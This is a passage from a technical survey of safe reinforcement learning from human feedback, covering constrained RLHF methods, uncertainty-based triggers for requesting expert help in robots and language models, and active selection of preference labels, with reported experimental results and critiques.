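The learner must start from a policy known to be safe, with some margin on every limit. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a language model already trained on good example replies. The designer also has to know the link functions and how quickly helpfulness and harmlessness can change with the policy's parameters. Near the limits, there must be some change of policy that increases all the small margins at once. If every way of making replies less insulting also made them reveal more private information, the learner could end up close to both limits with no way to move away from both. Finding a nearly optimal policy requires two further conditions on how well the parameters can represent good policies.

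Under these assumptions, the learner stays within the limits throughout training with high probability, and its final policy is within about ε of the best safe one. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the number of human answers is on the order of

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

where d is now the number of policy parameters, not of features. The first term comes from the margins. The learner needs about ε⁻² iterations, with ε⁻⁴ trajectories in each and ε⁻² evaluators for each trajectory. Using more trajectories cannot replace the evaluators, because converting the share of a few "safe" answers into a margin introduces a bias that averaging over trajectories doesn't remove. With numerical rewards and costs, the method of Ni and Kamgarpour needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories and no evaluators.

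Margin estimates must be this precise because the learner divides by them. With η = 0.05, underestimating a margin of 0.1 by 0.005 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.53, but underestimating a margin of 0.01 by the same amount raises it from 5 to 10.

Halving ε multiplies the first term by 2⁸ = 256 and the second by 128. For a policy with eight parameters:

| ε | ε⁻⁸ | d⁵ε⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 million | 328 billion |
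| 0.05 | 25.6 billion | 41.9 trillion |

Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term does not depend on d, the number of parameters. But that term is larger than the other only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 for eight parameters. At any accuracy a designer might realistically want, the number of parameters determines how much feedback is needed.

The constants also grow quickly with the number of limits. The margins are guaranteed to be at least cη, where c is at most 1/12 for one limit and about 1/105,000 for three. The first term contains a factor of 1/c⁶, which is at least about 3 million for one limit.

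### Two tests with simulated evaluators

For the first test, Chen and colleagues built a small artificial problem with 6 states, 3 actions, 3 limits and 18 policy parameters, in which helpful actions tended to be less safe. The best policy within the limits scored 5.31 for helpfulness, and the best policy without them scored 5.88 but broke all three limits. Training started from a safe policy that chose actions at random and scored 3.87. The comparison method was a zeroth-order primal–dual algorithm by Liu, Kline and Wei. Each method ran for 2,000 iterations with ten random seeds, once with 64 simulated evaluators per question and once with 8 evaluators and a quarter as many trajectories.

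| Method | Evaluators | Iterations outside the limits | Worst margin of any policy run | Final shortfall in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 64 | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | 8 | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal–dual | 64 | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal–dual | 8 | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

With 64 evaluators, ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of the initial shortfall of 1.44, and the primal–dual method closed about 94%. The primal–dual method's average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts, but its individual policies kept crossing the limits. These swings come from the penalty, so reducing noise by giving the method pairs with shared seeds lowered the share of unsafe iterations only from 66.6% to 64.1%. For ZO-LBPG, doubling the number of comparison pairs cut the shortfall from 0.58 to 0.48 without any loss of safety.

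The second test trained eight parameters added to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with one limit on harm. Two other models scored the replies for helpfulness and harm on scales from 0 to 5, and 256 simulated evaluators answered each question according to those scores. Over 300 iterations, ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while its safety margin fell from 0.89 to about 0.17. The primal–dual method reached a helpfulness of 2.94 and averaged 2.86 over its safe iterations, but 43.5% of its iterations had a negative estimated margin, the worst being −0.51. Training for helpfulness alone reached 3.52, but the margin fell to about −0.9 within 60 iterations.

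ZO-LBPG's smallest estimated margin in this test was +0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so ZO-LBPG may have slightly breached the limit. Both tests also replaced the theorem's widths with narrower ones computed from the data, so the safety they show is an empirical result.

The experiments needed more judgements than any group of people could have supplied. The batch sizes imply about 1.3 billion simulated judgements for each ZO-LBPG run in the first row of the table, 41 million for each in the second, and 157 million for each run with the language model. Using only eight parameters was also a way to limit the number of judgements, since the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of parameters.

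### Testing the finished policy

A designer who can keep unfinished policies away from users may need a guarantee only for the final one. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, offer this with a method called HC-RLHF. They train one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, both from comparisons, and set some prompts aside. The learner trains its policy against a deliberately strict version of the harm limit. It then runs the policy on the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the average predicted harm:

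average + t · (standard deviation) / √n

Here n is the number of reserved prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can fall back on the original model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and an allowed error probability of 10%, the average must be at least 0.10 below the limit to pass.

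The probability of returning a policy that breaks the limit is then at most 10% if the average is close to normally distributed and users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials with a small language model. This is only modest evidence, because a method with a 10% failure rate would have no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time. In a single trial at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

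The test measures predicted harm, so errors in the harm model can make its result wrong. A deeper problem is that the zero point is not fixed. Safe RLHF uses the absolute harm labels to push scores above or below zero, but Chittepu and colleagues leave out that part of the training and use only comparisons. Adding 3 to every harm score would fit their data equally well and could turn a pass into a failure. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning until someone calibrates the scores with absolute human judgements.

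### Staying close to a baseline

Comparisons between replies are enough to keep a safety limit when the limit is relative. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* scores each reply by its chance of beating the best one. Two replies are displayed each round, and the higher score from each round, summed over all rounds so far, must be at least a set fraction of what a trusted baseline would have scored.

The learner keeps a running safety budget. Suppose the baseline scores 0.45 in every round and the learner must achieve at least 95% of that, or 0.4275. Showing the baseline adds at least 0.0225 to the budget. If the learner can certify only that a more informative pair loses at most 1 unit of reward, showing that pair could use up 0.1775. The learner therefore needs eight rounds with the baseline before it can show the pair without risking a breach of the limit.

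The learner shows the baseline with the option it is most uncertain about, because comparing the baseline with itself would teach it nothing. The extra regret from this caution does not grow with the length of the run. In simulations with linear rewards, the safety limit was 95% of the baseline's cumulative score. An ordinary learner fell to 84% and stayed below the limit for about the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The cautious learner never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the ordinary learner's.

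This constraint suits a recommender that must not annoy its users. It limits harm poorly because the user sees both replies in a pair, and any pair that contains the baseline counts as safe even if the other reply is dangerous. The standard would also be harmful if the baseline were.

### What a trigger could save

None of these methods decides when to ask. The designer fixes ZO-LBPG's batch sizes in advance, and Liu, Kline and Wei also query a fixed number of evaluators in every iteration. HC-RLHF works from an existing set of comparisons. The conservative dueling learner chooses which pair to show but collects an answer in every round.

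A trigger could help ZO-LBPG most, because its batches are always large enough for the smallest margin that the theorem allows. The proof requires the error in a margin to be at most one eighth of the margin. In the language-model test, the largest allowed error would be 0.11 at the start and 0.02 at the end. The number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so the first iteration could meet this condition with about 1/27 as many as the last. Most of the saving would come early, though, because the learner moves towards the limit and then stays near it, where it needs precise answers every time.

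The learner could also take some steps without asking any questions. Suppose it has certified a margin of 0.5 and knows that each of its next ten steps can reduce the margin by at most 0.02. The margin will still be at least 0.3 after those steps, and the learner could wait to ask again until this lower bound falls to a set level. But it would need a valid bound on the effect of each step, which the current method gets from fresh comparisons.

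The existing safety proof does not cover either change. A new proof would have to show that the carried-over bounds stay below the true margins in all iterations at once, for every limit and for the changed copies as well as the main policy. It would also have to allow for batches whose size depends on the answers. A learner that kept asking until a policy looked safe would tend to stop after a lucky run of answers, so a confidence width for a fixed number of answers would be too narrow.

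Choosing each batch's size from earlier iterations only avoids that last difficulty, since the proof already conditions on the past. A step removes at most half of the cautious margin, so aiming for an error of one sixteenth of the last cautious margin would keep the error within one eighth of the new margin. The batch would still have to satisfy the proof's other condition, on the error in the combined gradient, which is stricter near the safety limit.

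## Estimating uncertainty in neural networks and robots

The methods so far assume that a learner can compute how much its surviving models disagree. For a weighted sum of five features, this takes a 5-by-5 matrix, Σ. A small neural network may have a million weights, so Σ would have a trillion entries. The earlier count for Γ = 0.2, at 24 queries per direction, would grow to 24 million queries. The ellipsoid would also be the wrong shape, because a network's output is not a weighted sum of fixed features. Very different weights can fit the same answers equally well, and the learner would have to search for a new network at every request to find the most extreme prediction among them.

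Designers therefore replace the width with a score that takes less computation and that they expect to be high where the network is likely to be wrong. The proofs about regret and query counts do not apply to such a score, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Substitutes for the confidence width

One replacement for the whole confidence set is to train several networks and check whether they agree. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this for a robot that imitates a person. Each network learns from a different random resample of the person's demonstrations, and the uncertainty score is the variance of the actions they propose. If five networks propose steering values of 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10, the variance is 0.00004. If they propose −0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, it is 0.068, and the robot has reason to ask. Five networks are a small sample,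 so they can easily miss a model that would have disagreed.

Training five networks also takes about five times as much computation as training one. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) avoids this by checking whether a state is new. The learner computes several random weighted sums of the numbers that describe a state and keeps only their signs, which form a short code. Similar states tend to get the same code. With ten signs, two states whose description vectors are 2 degrees apart share a code about 89% of the time, and two that are 30 degrees apart do so about 16%. A state counts as new if nobody has yet given feedback on a state with the same code.

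Familiar states can still be dangerous. A feeding robot may have moved a spoon towards a person's mouth many times, but a small error near the mouth matters more than a large one in empty space. Hoque and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the robot's chance of completing its task from its current state, giving less weight to later success. The predicted risk is 1 minus this estimate.

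The last substitute is based on the learner's progress rather than on individual predictions. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* by Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), the learner asks when its performance stops improving or gets worse.

### Doubt that answers can remove

A network may be unsure because it has seen too few examples or because the answers themselves vary, as they do when an expert's margin is close to zero. More answers help only in the first case, so they won't help if reviewers split evenly on whether a joke is acceptable.

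A single network's output cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose two networks predict the chance that a reviewer will call a reply safe. Both predict 50% for one reply, but for another, one predicts 10% and the other 90%. The average prediction is 50% for both replies, so its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for both. The average entropy of the separate predictions is 1 bit for the first reply and 0.47 bits for the second. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average prediction leaves 0 bits for the first reply and 0.53 bits for the second, which measures the disagreement that more answers could resolve. A learner that ranks questions by the entropy of the average prediction would keep asking about the joke.

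A system that asks only in new states can ask too little. Noise never makes it repeat a question, because a state stops being new after one answer, but one noisy answer may be far from enough. Stalled progress cannot distinguish noise from ignorance, because a learner also stops improving once it reaches its best possible performance.

### Asking only about new trajectories

Chirra and colleagues built their method, RLSF, for tasks where the reward is known but the safety cost is not. The learner alternates between acting and training. It queries an evaluator after each batch of trajectories, so it does not have to wait for an answer in the middle of a task. It shows the evaluator only the trajectories with at least a set number of novel states. The evaluator divides each trajectory into segments and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

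The learner then has to work out which states made a segment unsafe. RLSF gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the estimated chance that a state is safe approaches the fraction of its appearances that were in safe segments. The learner treats the state as unsafe if this fraction is below half. A more obvious approach is to multiply the estimated chances that each state is safe, but if each of 500 states has a 99% chance, the product is only 0.7%, and training on such products is unstable.

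An unsafe state never appears in a correctly labelled safe segment, so with enough feedback the learner recognises it. But the learner can misjudge a safe state as unsafe if it often appears in the same segments as unsafe ones. If a robot crosses the same harmless doorway at the start of 100 trajectories and later hits something in 70 of them, only 30% of the trajectories containing the doorway are labelled safe, and the learner avoids it. The learner therefore overestimates the cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the estimated cost also meets the limit on the true cost, provided the feedback covers every state.

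The table compares RLSF with SIM, an earlier method that imitates good trajectories, and with an algorithm that knows the true costs. In the first three tasks, "unsafe" is the share of steps that break the limit. In the last two, it is the total cost per episode, with a limit of 40.

| Task | Trajectories shown by RLSF | Return: RLSF | Return: SIM | Return: costs known | Unsafe: RLSF | Unsafe: SIM |
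|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle: circle without leaving a strip | 890 | 36.4 | 22.3 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 35.2% |
| Car Circle: the same with a car | 1,063 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Walker2d: walk below a speed limit | 4,170 | 2,783 | 993 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0% |
| Point Goal: reach a target without collisions | 7,892 | 24.7 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 35.1 | 52.8 |
| Car Goal: the same with a car | 3,867 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 33.3 |

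The figures for RLSF and SIM are averages over six runs, while the column for known costs shows the best run, which puts RLSF at a disadvantage in the comparison. Across RLSF's tasks, the evaluator saw between 647 and 7,892 trajectories. SIM and a second baseline received feedback on every trajectory they generated, on the order of 10,000.

Those trajectories took very different amounts of work to label. In the Circle and Walker2d tasks, the evaluator gave one label per trajectory. In the Goal tasks it labelled every step, so 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps needed about 7.9 million labels. Chirra and colleagues chose single-step segments for these tasks because collisions there are rare and brief. With longer segments, one collision would cause hundreds of harmless states to be labelled unsafe, and in their tests the overestimated costs reduced performance sharply. A script with access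 to the true costs supplied all the labels, which no team of reviewers could have done.

In a direct test, the novelty rule did better than choosing trajectories by entropy, which did better than choosing them at random. The novelty rule used about 1,950 queries, while the alternatives had a budget of 2,000. These results are averages of only three runs.

Overestimated costs are also hard to correct, because the learner avoids areas it wrongly considers dangerous and never collects the feedback that would show they are safe. When it underestimates a danger, it enters the area and the evaluator corrects it. Chirra and colleagues saw overly cautious policies when they kept only recent feedback, and suggest that this loop is partly why. Raising the safety limit slightly to compensate improved the return in Car Circle, but too large an increase would void the guarantee.

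### Asking when learning stalls

In SPARQ, the method of Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, the learner queries an oracle when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It can query only if some budget remains and a fixed number of steps have passed since its last query. The oracle then chooses the action, and the query reduces the reward by a small amount.

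The test was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with 50,000 training steps per method.

| Rule | Final success | Share of budget used | Return after a price of 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ succeeded as often as a learner that always asked, with half as many questions. Asking at random did too, with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and a higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was deliberately simple, so many moments were equally good for a question, and they see SPARQ's advantage in a steadier flow of questions and an explicit cap. The query counts support their explanation, since the learner that always asked made only 1.33 queries per successful episode. An episode therefore apparently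 lasted one or two steps, which left hardly any choice of when to ask. The evidence so far supports asking only some of the time, but it doesn't show that asking when progress stalls is better than asking at random.

Another problem with SPARQ is that its trigger keeps firing at the end of training, when progress stops because there is nothing left to learn. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest switching the trigger off once success has stayed above a set level.

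### Choosing the form of the question

A learner can also save effort by choosing what kind of answer to request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers a robot that must learn which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase. The robot can request a correction, a demonstration, a ranking of two actions or approval of an action, among other forms of feedback. Each form has a known cost and a known chance of getting a reply.

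The robot first groups similar states. It takes more questions from the groups where the latest answers differed most from its earlier predictions, and at least one from every group. Then it scores each form of feedback by

chance of a reply / (cost × remaining error) + bonus for rarely used forms

The remaining error is how much the robot's model differs from the collected answers after training on them. Suppose corrections have a 60% chance of a reply, a cost of 3 and a remaining error of 0.1, while approvals have a 90% chance of a reply, a cost of 1 and a remaining error of 0.6. Without the bonus, corrections score 2.0 and approvals score 1.5, so the robot requests corrections despite their higher cost.

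In four simulated tasks, this method caused side effects no larger than those of the alternatives. Avoiding side effects took longer. In a navigation task where some damage was unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49 with the method and 36 for a robot that ignored side effects. Using corrections alone also worked well with few answers, but it requires a person to watch the robot constantly. Programs simulated the feedback in three tasks, and the fourth, an Atari game, used recordings of human play and eye movements. The method assumes that every reply is immediate and correct.

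### Paying for advice only when it should change the outcome

All these triggers ask where the learner is unsure, or where it is doing badly, without estimating what an answer would be worth. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that value before each question. Their adviser is a language model that suggests an action, and each call has a price c. The learner

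1. predicts which replies the adviser might give, including one that it cannot read;
2. works out what it would do after each reply, which may be to reject the advice;
3. estimates how much reward would follow in each case, compared with not asking;
4. averages these gains, weighted by the probability of each reply;
5. subtracts an allowance β for error in the estimate, and asks if the result is at least c.

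Here β is an error allowance, not the radius of an ellipsoid. Suppose advice has a 30% chance of adding 0.2 to the reward and otherwise leaves the learner's action unchanged. The expected gain is 0.06. If c = 0.03, the learner asks when β = 0.02, because 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 is greater than c, but it does not ask when β = 0.05, because the difference is then only 0.01.

The learner does not have to follow the advice it requests. A separate test certifies an action only if the lower bound on its value is within a tolerance of the highest upper bound among all actions.

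The theorem about queries assumes that the true gain is always within β of the estimate. Under that assumption, every question the system asks is worth asking, and until the budget runs out, the system loses at most twice the sum of the β values relative to a rule that knows each question's true gain. That rule ignores whether a question would be better saved for later, so the theorem doesn't bound regret over the whole run. A second theorem does, but only if the underlying learner performs well on the sequence of states that the advice produces. An ordinary regret guarantee for the learner is not enough, because advice changes which states the learner sees and learns from. On a small artificial problem, the total loss of one advised learner grew almost in proportion to time.

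Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, served as advisers in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. The table shows the results with the smaller adviser over 60 episodes, averaged over 20 runs.

| Rule | Return, go to an object | Calls | Return, local version | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
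| Value-of-advice gate | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

With the larger adviser, the gate made 82 calls on the first task, again compared with about 3,400. Always asking was worse than never asking because the adviser's mistakes overrode a learner that was improving. On the second task, the gate kept calling the adviser but brought no measurable gain.

Shihab and colleagues also compared the gate with simpler rules that made the same number of calls. The gate did no better than a rule that made all its calls early in each episode, and it clearly beat random timing in only one of four comparisons. The gain came from asking rarely, and using the gate to choose when to ask added no measurable benefit.

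The theorem does not cover the version that worked. The proof holds for a β of about 2.14, which is larger than any possible gain, so the system never asked when it used that value. The version that worked used a β of about 0.002, fitted to data.

### Handing control to an expert

A robot that learns from recorded demonstrations soon makes a small error and reaches a state that was not in the demonstrations. Interactive imitation learning lets an expert take over in such states. The learner then trains on the expert's actions, so each request for a takeover yields a sequence of training examples.

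Hoque and colleagues describe several ways to decide when an expert should take control from a robot. HG-DAgger leaves the decision to the expert, who has to watch the robot all the time. SafeDAgger, from 2017, predicts how far the robot's action differs from the expert's and requests help when the difference is large. But a large difference can be harmless while a gripper moves through free space, and a small one can matter when the gripper closes on an object. EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement among networks to decide. LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's test but makes it harder to return control to the robot, so takeovers are fewer and longer.

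ThriftyDAgger uses both disagreement and predicted risk to decide when the robot should ask for help. The designer sets a target rate, such as 1% of steps, and the robot asks when either score is in the top 1% of that score's values in the states it has visited. The expert keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the expert's and the predicted risk is below its median. Because the target applies to each score separately, the combined rate can be nearly twice the target. In one test, disagreement triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

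In that test, a simulated arm had to place a ring over a peg. After training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, HG-DAgger in 57, LazyDAgger in 48 and SafeDAgger in 24. With either the novelty or the risk score removed, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in only 49. The full method also required the most human actions per successful training episode, about 44 compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help available. HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 without help, but the difference is too small to mean much.

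*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) replaces these scores with a learned prediction of when an expert would step in. Its method, AIM, trains a network to score the expert's own action −1 and a robot action that differs too much from it +1. The network also learns to give higher scores in states that lead to such differences, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. As the robot improves, fewer of its actions get a high score. An expert has to supervise only the first one or two trajectories.

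In a driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert involvement for each method, the AIM robot completed 82% of test routes, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert, a trained network, completed 84%. Cai and colleagues ran no experiments with people.

### What takeovers demand of people

The number of requests is a poor measure of a person's effort if every interruption takes time to recover from. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

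number of takeovers × (switching delay + actions per takeover)

with the delay measured in steps. They also tested the burden on ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps per method. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching game that demanded concentration. With HG-DAgger they had to watch the robots instead.

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
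|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Average time robots stood idle, in steps | – | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Pairs of cards found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

If each switch counts as ten steps, the burden is 455 for SafeDAgger, 320 for LazyDAgger and 258 for ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger required only 7% more human actions than LazyDAgger, so most of the difference between them comes from interruptions. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with the other two methods. Robots sat idle when several needed help at once, because they had to queue for one person. The study had only ten participants, but the difference in completed tasks is large compared with the variation between sessions.

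These results measure the outcome of supervision and do not separate out the participants' mistakes. Most of the other experiments exclude such mistakes altogether:

| Method | Who or what answered |
|---|---|
| RLSF | A script that knew the true costs |
| SPARQ | A simulated oracle |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | Programs in three tasks, recorded human play in one |
| Value-of-advice gate | Language models in BabyAI, simulated advisers in other tests |
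| ThriftyDAgger | People |
| AIM | Trained networks |

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used programs in place of human supervisors because real supervision takes a huge amount of work and can slow training unacceptably. But unlike programs, people can get tired or misread a scene. In RLSF, a reviewer who wrongly marks one 1,000-step trajectory as unsafe adds 1,000 wrong labels.

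Abel and colleagues bound the harm from one kind of human error, misjudging the value of actions. Suppose a supervisor's estimate of each action's long-term value is off by at most b, and the supervisor blocks only actions that seem more than 2b worse than the best. Then the best action always remains available, and no permitted action is more than 4b worse than it. With b = 0.05, a single permitted mistake loses at most 0.2 in long-term value, assuming the robot acts perfectly afterwards. Repeated mistakes can add up, and the bound does not cover a supervisor who is distracted or arrives late.

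### When the network is confidently wrong

The most serious failure of these triggers occurs when a network is wrong but certain, because no query is triggered and so no answer exposes the error. Cai and colleagues give an example from the driving simulator in which the car in front turned suddenly and the expert saw a need to intervene, but the variance among the networks stayed below the threshold. Networks that learn from the same demonstrations can share the same gaps in what they have learned.

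Each of the other scores can fail in a similar way. A novelty score misses a dangerous state that has the same code as a safe one, and a risk estimate can be wrong because it also comes from a network. Asking a language model several times is not a reliable safeguard either, because repeated calls tend to reproduce the same error, as Shihab and colleagues note. Percentile thresholds guarantee that the robot asks about something, but a faulty score still picks the wrong cases. Stalled progress does not depend on the network's confidence, so it can reveal an error, but only one that lowers measured performance.

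To test for this failure, a system can query a small random sample of the cases in which the trigger did not fire. Random questions were used earlier to detect changes in the reviewers' standards, but here they estimate how often the learner is wrong when it does not ask. The sampling must not depend on the uncertainty score, and before each answer arrives, the system must log the action the learner would have taken.

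Suppose the assistant asks about 2,000 of its 100,000 requests, and a reviewer checks a random 196 of the other 98,000 replies (one in 500). If four are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 5%. That is about 2,000 mistakes among the requests it didn't ask about. If none is wrong, the rate is probably below 3/196, or 1.5%, which could still mean about 1,500 mistakes. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 replies and find no errors.

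Uniform random checks will probably miss rare disasters. If ten of the 98,000 replies the assistant gave without asking would delete something irreplaceable, 196 random checks have only a 2% chance of including one. The designer can check risky actions more often. Suppose 1,000 of those replies involve deletion. Checking one in five of them gives about 200 checks of deletions, where a uniform sample would give about two. If the designer still checks one in 500 of the other replies, an estimate of the overall error rate should count each mistake found among the deletions as five and each mistake found elsewhere as 500. When an action can't be undone, the assistant has to get an answer before it acts.

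The designer should also check calibration separately on the cases where advice is predicted to help. Shihab and colleagues calibrated their gate on randomly chosen opportunities, and the allowance β covered the error in 97% of held-out cases, but in only 47% of those where advice was predicted to help. The overall figure was high because of the many cases where advice would have changed nothing. Fitting a separate allowance for the cases where advice was predicted to help raised their coverage to 85%, still below the 90% target.

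When the expert is a program, the check can cover every step. Cai and colleagues compared the robot's action with the expert's in all states that called for hard braking or a sharp turn, whether or not the robot had asked. In those states, the variance-based networks kept deviating from the expert for longer than AIM did. A human expert would have to judge a sample of recorded moments instead, and Hoque and colleagues point out that people find it hard to say what a robot should do in an unfamiliar state without taking the controls. In some of the random checks on robots, the expert should therefore take control.

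## Choosing which language-model comparisons to label

A developer training a language model can usually prepare the questions in advance, whereas a robot has to decide whether to ask about each situation as it arises. Generating replies costs much less than paying people to compare them. Eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts give 28 possible pairs per prompt and 28,000 in all, but the developer may have money for only 1,000 labels.

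A developer can go through the pairs in order and use a trigger to decide whether to request a label for each one, but then the total number of labels is known only at the end. In pool-based selection, the developer scores all the pairs first and sends the highest-scoring ones to reviewers, so the number of labels is known in advance. But scoring each pair separately can fill the batch with near-copies. If the model is unsure about tax questions, the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs may all be about tax, even though a few dozen labels would remove most of the uncertainty. A good pool method therefore has to choose the pairs jointly.

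Most of the experiments below use direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no separate reward model, because it defines a reply's reward through the language model itself:

reward = τ · ln( probability of the reply now / probability before training )

Here τ is a fixed scale. For each labelled pair, training raises the reward of the preferred reply relative to the other.

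### ADPO and the labels a model gives itself

In 2024, Ji and colleagues adapted their algorithm APPO to direct preference optimization (DPO). The result, active DPO (ADPO), lacks APPO's guarantees. It replaces the confidence width with the absolute difference between the two replies' predicted rewards. If this difference is below Γ, the learner requests a label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own predicted preference, called a pseudo-label. With Γ = 1.5, the learner requests a label unless the model gives one reply at least an 82% chance of being preferred. Before training, every predicted difference is zero, so the learner always requests a label at first.

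The inequality in the paper's equation 6.2 is reversed. As printed, it would make the learner ask when the difference is large, which contradicts both the surrounding text and the results. In the tests, raising Γ from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of labels from 16,000 to 43,000, whereas the printed rule would have reduced it. The formula for a version without pseudo-labels has the same error, so implementing ADPO from the paper requires reversing both inequalities.

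Ji and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a dataset of 62,000 prompts with two replies each. The table shows the model's average score on six standard tests and its scores on two of them, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six |
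|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 40.36 | 27.90 | 57.29 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 41.88 | 29.72 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.41 | 30.17 | 58.60 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.56 | 24.41 | 58.59 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.20 | 29.26 | 58.80 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels, Γ = 1.0 | 40,000 | 41.62 | 28.73 | 58.44 |

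With a threshold of Γ = 1.5, ADPO scored 59.01 using 32,000 labels, compared with 58.66 for DPO using 62,000. Ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the saving in labels was available without any selection rule. ADPO's 0.35-point lead over full DPO comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five tests, ADPO averaged 0.31 points less than full DPO. The threshold of 1.5 was also the best of the four tested.

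Ji and colleagues give one score per setting, with no range over repeated runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) repeated a DPO run with five random seeds, using a different model and different tests from Ji's. The average score had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so a single lead of 0.35 points is weak evidence.

The results also do not show how much human work ADPO saves. Ji and colleagues call the labels human, but the dataset appears to be a version of UltraFeedback. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the preferences in UltraFeedback come from a language model that scores the replies.

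Much of ADPO's effect, both good and bad, comes from the pseudo-labels. Without them, its average score was between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly below that of DPO stopped early, so choosing which comparisons to label brought no gain by itself. With Γ = 1.0, about 46,000 of the 62,000 training pairs had pseudo-labels, and the GSM8K score fell to 20.39, well below its level before preference training. Ji and colleagues suspect that overfitting and unstable training caused the drop.

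At the same threshold of 1.0, adding pseudo-labels also cut the number of labels the learner requested from 40,000 to 16,000. This is probably because training on a predicted preference widens the predicted difference, which makes the model appear more confident about similar pairs. If the prediction was wrong, this training reinforces the error and the learner stops requesting labels that could correct it. Random checks on the pairs that the model labelled itself can reveal these errors.

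### Telling a tie from ignorance

ADPO treats a small predicted difference between two replies as a sign of uncertainty about which is better, but the replies may be equally good. If one is "Paris" and the other is "The capital is Paris", the difference stays near zero however many labels the developer buys, as it does with the joke that divides reviewers.

To separate a tie from ignorance, the learner needs a range for the difference as well as an estimate. Here are three pairs of replies:

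| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width of range | Half-width minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nearly identical replies | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B: unfamiliar subject | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C: unfamiliar subject, one reply much worse | 1.50 | 0.90 | −0.60 |

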